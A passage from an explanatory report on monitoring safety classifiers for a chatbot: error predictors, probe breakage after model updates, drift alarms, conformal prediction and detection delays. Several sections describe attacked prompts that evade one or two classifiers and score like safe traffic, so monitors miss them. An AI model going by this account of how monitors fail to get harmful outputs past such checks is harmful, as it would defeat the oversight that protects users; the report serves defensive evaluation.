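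However, Leong set the alarm at a level that 5% of clean inputs exceed, which would produce about 50,000 alarms a month at the company. An attacker with access to both classifiers can also attack them together. In a separate experiment on two versions of a related classifier, a joint attack fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had first recognised as harmful.

### CorrectGuard and learned error predictors

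A third option is to train a model to predict when the safety classifier is wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) did this in *CorrectGuard* for settings where people can't read the traffic but a model can. Their predictor takes an input and the classifier's decision, and estimates whether the decision is correct. They tested it with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation on 13 datasets.

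The simplest baseline assumes that every decision the safety classifier makes is correct, so its accuracy equals the classifier's. The table compares this baseline with the best predictor for each classifier, which was always a version of GPT-5.4 given an instruction and ten examples.

| Safety classifier | Classifier's accuracy | Predictor's accuracy | Gain (points) | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
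| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 | 9 of 13 |

The gains are smaller for the two stronger classifiers, which is expected because there are only two labels. Predicting that a decision is wrong amounts to choosing the other label, so a predictor that is right 84% of the time is also a safety classifier with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.4 is roughly 80% accurate at this in all three rows, so the gain depends largely on how inaccurate the original classifier was. A company with a classifier as accurate as GPT-5.4 might gain nothing.

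The predictors that give probabilities are also poorly calibrated. Even the best one's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, which is too large an error to distinguish a 2% miss rate from a 6% one. Faulkner and colleagues therefore present CorrectGuard as a way to rank decisions, not to estimate overall accuracy. Using their best predictors to select the most reliable decisions, they could keep between 37.5% and 52% of all decisions with an error rate of 15%. The company could use such a ranking to choose outputs for a stratified audit.

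In some settings, even a model is not allowed to read the text. Faulkner and colleagues gave a small neural network only a noisy binary fingerprint of each input, and the gains fell to between −0.5 and 3.1 points.

### When the language model itself changes

A probe takes a language model's activations as input, so an update to that model can break the probe even if users behave as before. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such an update with a simple toxic-comment classifier. Its inputs were embeddings, lists of 896 or 1,024 numbers that a language model computes for each comment. They trained the classifier on the original embeddings and tested it on embeddings with random noise added.

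As the noise rose to a standard deviation of about 0.02, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, the level of guessing. The classifier's mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues call these silent failures, because a company that monitored only average confidence might think the classifier still worked.

The noise was much larger than it sounds. The paper describes it as turning each embedding by about 1°. But every embedding has length 1, and by the paper's own formula the noise applies to each of its 896 numbers separately. The total noise then has a length of

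0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

which turns the embedding by about 31°. Sahoo and colleagues tested no real model update, and they acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. Random noise also affects every text independently, while an update may move similar texts in similar ways. They report that moving every embedding in one fixed direction caused a similar collapse. This is hard to explain, because such a move adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier and should barely change the AUC.

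The experiment shows that confidence can stay high after a classifier stops working, but not that ordinary updates cause this. Before releasing an update, the company can check for itself by running its 10,000 labelled outputs through the new model and measuring the probe's miss rate on the new activations, which requires no new labels. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update, but this check would show whether the company needs to.

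### Drift alarms

A drop in mean confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 is small, but a company could easily detect it in thousands of scores. Drift alarms look for such changes. Leong compared the most recent w scores with a fixed set of earlier scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = the largest value, over all x, of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and choosing a value that the largest D exceeded in only about 3% of them.

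In 86.8% of 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the alarm sounded after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With w = 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. However, the streams changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than a small increase in attacks in ordinary traffic. Leong therefore describes this as a test of detecting changed scores, not reduced accuracy.

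Replacing a share ε of the traffic can move the underlying distribution by at most ε. If harmful outputs at the company doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, D would change by about 0.001, far too little to notice in a window of 100. In one of Leong's simulations, the alarm detected shifted prompts 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over a long period, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts.

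False alarms are also a problem. Depending on the classifier, the alarm sounded on 2% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts. At those rates, a million outputs a month, or 2,000 streams, would produce roughly 40 to 190 false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, such as code and creative writing, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similarly mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's results on mixed traffic were contradictory, since its false alarm rate barely changed in one run but it raised false alarms constantly in another.

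A fully successful attack may not change a classifier's scores at all. Leong took 22 attacked prompts that had fooled one classifier and streamed them through its monitor. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most scored about 0.01, like safe traffic. Llama Guard gave the same prompts high scores, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

The sample is small, and the 40 runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they are not independent and do not give a reliable detection rate. Four of the prompts were also so long that the software cut off the attack before scoring them, and the classifier labelled those as harmful. But the result follows from how the monitor works, since it receives only scores and can't distinguish a harmful prompt from a safe one with the same score.

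### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a classifier return a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new items is equally likely. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but data with a trend over time are not. With 99 labelled items, the steps are:

1. For each item, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
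2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.35.
3. For a new output, include every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.35.
4. If the set contains exactly one label, use it. Otherwise, send the output to a person.

An output with an 80% probability of harm gets only the label "harmful", while one with a 50% probability gets neither label and goes to a person to decide. The guarantee holds because the new output's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

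The 90% guarantee is an average over all traffic. If only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, the prediction sets could leave out the correct label for every harmful output and still meet it. To get a guarantee for harmful outputs, the company would have to calibrate separately on them, and that guarantee would cover only future harmful outputs that are exchangeable with the old ones.

The weighted version allows for covariate shift by counting each labelled item, and the new item, in proportion to its importance weight. The threshold becomes the value below which 90% of the total weight lies. If the weights are correct, the guarantee holds again.

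Leong estimated the weights by training a model to distinguish old from new embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated them so completely that all 300 labelled items got the minimum weight. As in the earlier example of equal weights, the effective sample size did not reveal the problem. For the ShieldGemma classifier, the share of sets containing the correct label fell from 91.5% to 19% on paraphrased harmful prompts, and weighting raised it only to 19.5%. On another shift, compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised the share from 69% to 89.5%.

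It is hard to say how much these results apply to other settings. All the labelled items were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift. Reweighting harmless examples cannot show how the classifier scores harmful ones. Leong also replaced the new item's weight with a constant, so the theoretical guarantee would not have applied even with accurate weights for the other items.

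### Which failures monitoring can reveal, and how late

At a million outputs a month, the company's chatbot writes about 23 a minute, which gives a rough idea of the delays:

| Failure | What could reveal it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A model update breaks the probe | Testing the probe again on stored labelled outputs | None, if the company tests before release |
| Nearly all traffic changes at once | Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm | About 2 minutes |
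| A new kind of input, with unusual scores, makes up 4% of traffic | CUSUM, if its false alarms are under control | About 40 minutes |
| 180 missed outputs a month score just below the threshold | Stratified audit with 1,000 reviews near the threshold | Up to a month |
| 200 missed outputs a month score like safe traffic | Random audit with 1,000 reviews a month | About 5 months on average |

The fast alarms show only that scores have changed, so people still have to label some of the new traffic to find out whether the miss rate has risen. The 4% in the third row would be 40,000 outputs a month, 40 times the total number of harmful outputs the company receives. In the last row, about 1,000 harmful outputs would get through before a reviewer saw the first one. A judge model that detected the disguise could cut this delay to the time people need to check the outputs it flags, but if an attacker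 evaded both models, the company would have to wait for the random audit.
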